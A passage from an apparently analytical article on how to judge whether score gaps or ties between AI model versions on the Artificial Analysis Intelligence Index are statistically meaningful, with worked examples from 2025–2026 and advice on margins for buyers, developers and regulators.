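| FrontierCode 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 7.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.4 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 8.0 |

Comparing results task by task provides a further check, because two versions can solve the same number of tasks but not the same ones. If the versions are alike, their answers should differ about as often as one version's answers differ when the test is repeated. In a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, the same version gave a different answer the second time on 2.8% and 7.0% of questions.

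**Too noisy to tell.** If the interval extends beyond the margin, a tie doesn't show whether the true difference is larger than the margin. The standard error of the gap is enough to identify this case. GPT-6 Astra's effort settings may be an example. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* reported max and xhigh tied at 53, with high 2 points behind. In November, on a later version of the index, xhigh and high tied at 55, with max 2 points ahead. Max, the slowest setting, may have a larger advantage on the new tests, but noise could also explain the change.

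Scores on single components can also change. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 33.2% on GDP.pdf on 4 September and 31% five days later. A rerun alone could produce a change that large.

A new version can gain on some components and lose on others, leaving the total unchanged. The component scores show these changes, but each has to be compared with its own standard error. Suppose a version gains 5 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and loses 3.3 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each change moves the index by half a point, so they cancel. The gain is about 3 standard errors and almost certainly real, while the loss is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

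To test all nine evaluations at once, one can divide each gap by its standard error, square the results and add them up. If two versions were equally good on every evaluation, this sum would average 9 and exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. If the versions tie on total score but this sum is much larger, they have different strengths.

**Tests that can't detect the change.** When scores are near 0% or 100%, a small gap can hide a large improvement in capability. On Epoch AI's logistic curve with a slope of 0.21, a gain of 5 capability points raises a score of 50% to 74%, but a score of 96% to only 98.5%. On very hard tests, a large improvement may raise a score only from 1.5% to 4%.

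A benchmark also has to measure the relevant skill. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists the two models at 60% and 58% on AutomationBench-AA, a gap within the noise, but at 40% and 11% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The first result alone would have hidden a very large difference in command-line work. Identifying this kind of tie requires results from other tests, or a positive control that differs in the skill in question. Testing Kaplan's 75% copy with reasoning on similarly hid a change that was obvious with reasoning off.

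### The three claims of November 2026

The evidence supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on GPT-6 Astra. The 95% interval for the gain is 2.9 to 7.1 points. Because of rounding, the measured gap could be as small as 4 points, which still exceeds the ordinary threshold of 2.1 and the stricter 3.5 for readers who pick the most striking of 45 pairs. Changes in graders or servers could affect the size of the gain, but the shifts described earlier, typically 1 to 1.5 index points, are too small to reverse it.

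Three published component results account for only part of the gain:

| Component | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (OpenAI's figures) | – | 9 points higher | +1.35 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59% | 64% | +0.5 |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | 51% | 59% | −0.4 |

The last row is uncertain because the older hallucination rate dates from September, before the test's latest revision. The 5-point rise on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is only about 1.1 standard errors, so the evidence for that component is much weaker than the evidence for the total. The remaining 3.5 points must come from the other components.

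Artificial Analysis also found no gain on its Coding Agent Index. The evidence that OpenAI now has the second-best model is weaker than the evidence for a 5-point gain, because GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, by only about 2 points. For models from different developers, that is about 1.5 standard errors.

**GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on GPT-6.1 Sol.** This is probably an improvement, but the evidence is not conclusive because the 95% interval, −0.1 to 4.1 points, includes zero. For someone with no prior view, the new version is about 97% likely to be better at tasks of this kind, ignoring rounding and faults in the testing. The equivalence bound is 3.8 points, so the result doesn't show that the two versions are practically equal either.

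The evidence is stronger on the index's own tasks. The standard error for a rerun is 0.85 points, so a gap of 2 points is 2.4 standard errors, and the new version would probably come out ahead again. Rounding matters a lot for other tasks of the same kind, because a reported gap of 2 points could be as small as 1.1 points, which is only one standard error, or as large as 2.9 points, which is 2.7 standard errors and clearly significant.

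Sol's 3-point loss on the Coding Agent Index should be read with caution because it includes a 14-point fall on the question-answering test. In September, the published scores on that index were close to a plain average of three tests. If that was still true in November, that fall lowered Sol's index score by 4.7 points, and its scores on the other two tests must have risen by about 5 percentage points combined. A developer who uses Sol to answer questions about a large codebase would want to know about the 14-point fall, regardless of the total score.

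**GPT-6.2 Sol tied with GPT-6 Astra at 57.** The scores support the conclusion that the models are within about 2 points of each other, or 2.3 if they have less in common than successive versions usually do, but not that they are within 1 point. The tie applies only to the total. Sol's hallucination rate was 55%, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and models that differ so much in cost may well differ more on other components.

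This tie is still useful because Sol costs roughly $0.94 per index task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Even if Sol is really 2 points worse, many buyers would accept that to save 85%.

### GPT-6 Astra and the predecessor it tied with

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index, the same score that Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GLM-5.2* gives for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times Sol's, so a buyer who looked only at the index had little reason to switch.

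The tie lasted about a day. Version 4.2, announced on 4 September, put GPT-6 Astra 4 points ahead, and version 4.3 widened the lead to 6. Artificial Analysis published many of the component changes. The last column shows what each would be worth under the weights of November's version 5.0.1:

| Component | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Index points at November weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 92% | 51% | +2.05 |
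| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 40% | 59% | +1.90 |
| AA-Briefcase | – | about 90 Elo higher | +0.68 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 60% | 69% | +0.45 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | – | 4 points higher | +0.40 |
| GDP.pdf | 27% | 31% | +0.20 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | – | about 45 Elo lower | not in the index |

The listed gains add up to 5.7 points. Some of these tests have changed since September, so the total is only a rough guide to how much improvement the older index missed or cancelled out.

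The tie seems to have had two causes. Version 4.1.1 of the index already included AA-Omniscience, so losses on other tests must have offset the large drop in hallucinations. One of those losses was probably on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office tasks, where GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating fell. Version 4.1.1 also didn't reflect some of the improvement, because it included the saturated science test GPQA Diamond and lacked AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, on which GPT-6 Astra did better.

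R&D World reported at the launch that GPT-6 Astra was in third place, 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The same revisions brought the two level on version 4.3. GPT-6.2 Astra's 5-point gain could also depend on the choice of tests.

### What became of the tie between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2

In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shared first place on version 3 of the index. Aigazine reported a score of 73 for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 70. Artificial Analysis released version 4 in January 2026 and rescored the models:

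| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (highest effort) | 73 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

The tie became a 3-point lead for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 3 points behind Gemini to 1 point ahead, so the 3-point gap was no more stable than the tie.

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that version 4 dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered. On one of them, the mathematics test AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 96.68%, so that test could hardly have separated them. The new tests showed differences in both directions. Gemini had the best net score on AA-Omniscience, at 13, because it answered 54% of the questions correctly, although its hallucination rate was 88%. GPT-5.2 led on CritPt, with 11.6% to Gemini's 9.1%, and had the highest rating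 on GDPval-AA.

GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests that Artificial Analysis valued in January, but that doesn't prove it had been the better model all along. A 3-point gap between rival models could still be partly noise, and any two models that tie on one set of tests will probably score at least slightly differently on another. We also can't tell from these few cases how often tied models later separate, because people are more likely to notice when they do.

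### Choosing a margin for the decision

The right margin depends on what happens if the reader is wrong.

A buyer can derive it from costs. A cheaper model is worth using as long as the extra failures cost less than the savings:

margin = saving per task / cost of one failure

GPT-6.2 Sol saves about $5.30 per task compared with GPT-6 Astra. If a failed task costs $100 to fix, the buyer can accept a success rate up to 5.3 percentage points lower. If it costs $1,000, the buyer can accept a drop of only 0.5 points. If we treat one index point as one percentage point of success, the tie at 57 is enough to justify choosing Sol for buyers whose failures cost less than about $300 each. That conversion is crude, and a buyer with much at stake should test both models on their own tasks.

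The buyer only needs to rule out that the cheaper model is worse by more than the margin, since it doesn't matter if that model is actually better. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and it also helps with small gains. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, Artificial Analysis reported a "small Intelligence gain" over Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. Someone choosing between the two doesn't need to know whether the gain is real, only that Neon isn't much worse.

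A developer checking an update for regressions needs a narrower margin, especially if millions of people will receive the update automatically. Missing a decline may also be worse than investigating a false alarm. Kaplan points out that the conventional 80% chance of detection may then be too low. Raising it to 90% multiplies the minimum detectable difference by 1.16, and raising it to 95% multiplies it by 1.29. On the index, the minimum rises from 3.0 points to 3.5 or 3.9.

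The index total is therefore a poor regression test, and the developer should set a margin for each important skill. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's safety study, the overall score across seven areas did not change, although two areas shifted clearly. A developer can do more than an outside reader because it has the result of every attempt and can run more attempts.

A government or laboratory may want to know whether a new model is much stronger than the last one, for example because stricter safety checks would then apply. The gain must then be compared with a threshold some distance above zero. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain of 5 points has a 90% interval of 3.2 to 6.8, which rules out a gain of less than 3 points or more than 7. If the threshold is 6 points, whether the checks apply depends on who has the burden of proof. They apply if the developer has to show that the gain was smaller than 6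 points, but not if the regulator has to show that it was larger.

Such a rule should compare each model with a fixed earlier one as well as with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise a developer could gain 10 points over five releases without crossing the threshold, because no single 2-point gain would be significant.

The Artificial Analysis index is not well suited to this purpose. Its scale changes with each major revision, and none of its nine evaluations measures, for example, how well a model can break into computer systems. If the relevant tests are saturated, a regulator relying on a tie could clear a model that is far more capable than its predecessor. A regulator would need tests of the specific dangerous abilities, hard enough that the next few models won't reach the maximum score.

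### Reading a reported gap or tie

These steps use the error estimates for version 5.0.1 of the index:

1. Check that both scores come from the same index version and that the effort settings suit the comparison. Also check that both are measured results. Raschka notes that some model pages show an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending.
2. Decide how large a difference would change your decision, and write it down as the margin.
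3. Add and subtract 1.8 points from the gap to get the 90% interval. Use 2.3 points for models from different developers.
4. If the whole interval is inside the margin, treat the models as equivalent for this decision. If the gap is more than 2.1 points, or 2.7 for different developers, treat the higher-scoring model as better on this kind of test. If neither is true, the question is open.
5. Look at the components for large changes in opposite directions and for scores near 0% or 100%.
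6. Look for results on the work you care about, preferably your own.

Readers have to rely on assumed errors in the third step because they lack the data to calculate the real ones. To make the comparison exact, publishers would have to release:

- The result of each model on each task. For private tests, anonymous task labels would be enough for a paired comparison, and the questions could stay secret.
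- The result of every repeat, so that readers can separate luck on individual attempts from real differences between tasks.
- Unrounded scores for the total and all components.
- Labels for tasks that share a source, such as the four projects in AA-Briefcase, so that readers can allow for related tasks.
- The date, effort setting, harness and grader version for each score, and ideally a retest of the old version alongside the new one.

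Epoch AI already publishes scores to two decimal places with an interval for each model, and Artificial Analysis publishes intervals for Elo ratings. Neither kind of interval gives the error of the gap between two models. Calculating that error requires the task-level results or, for Epoch's index, the joint posterior draws.
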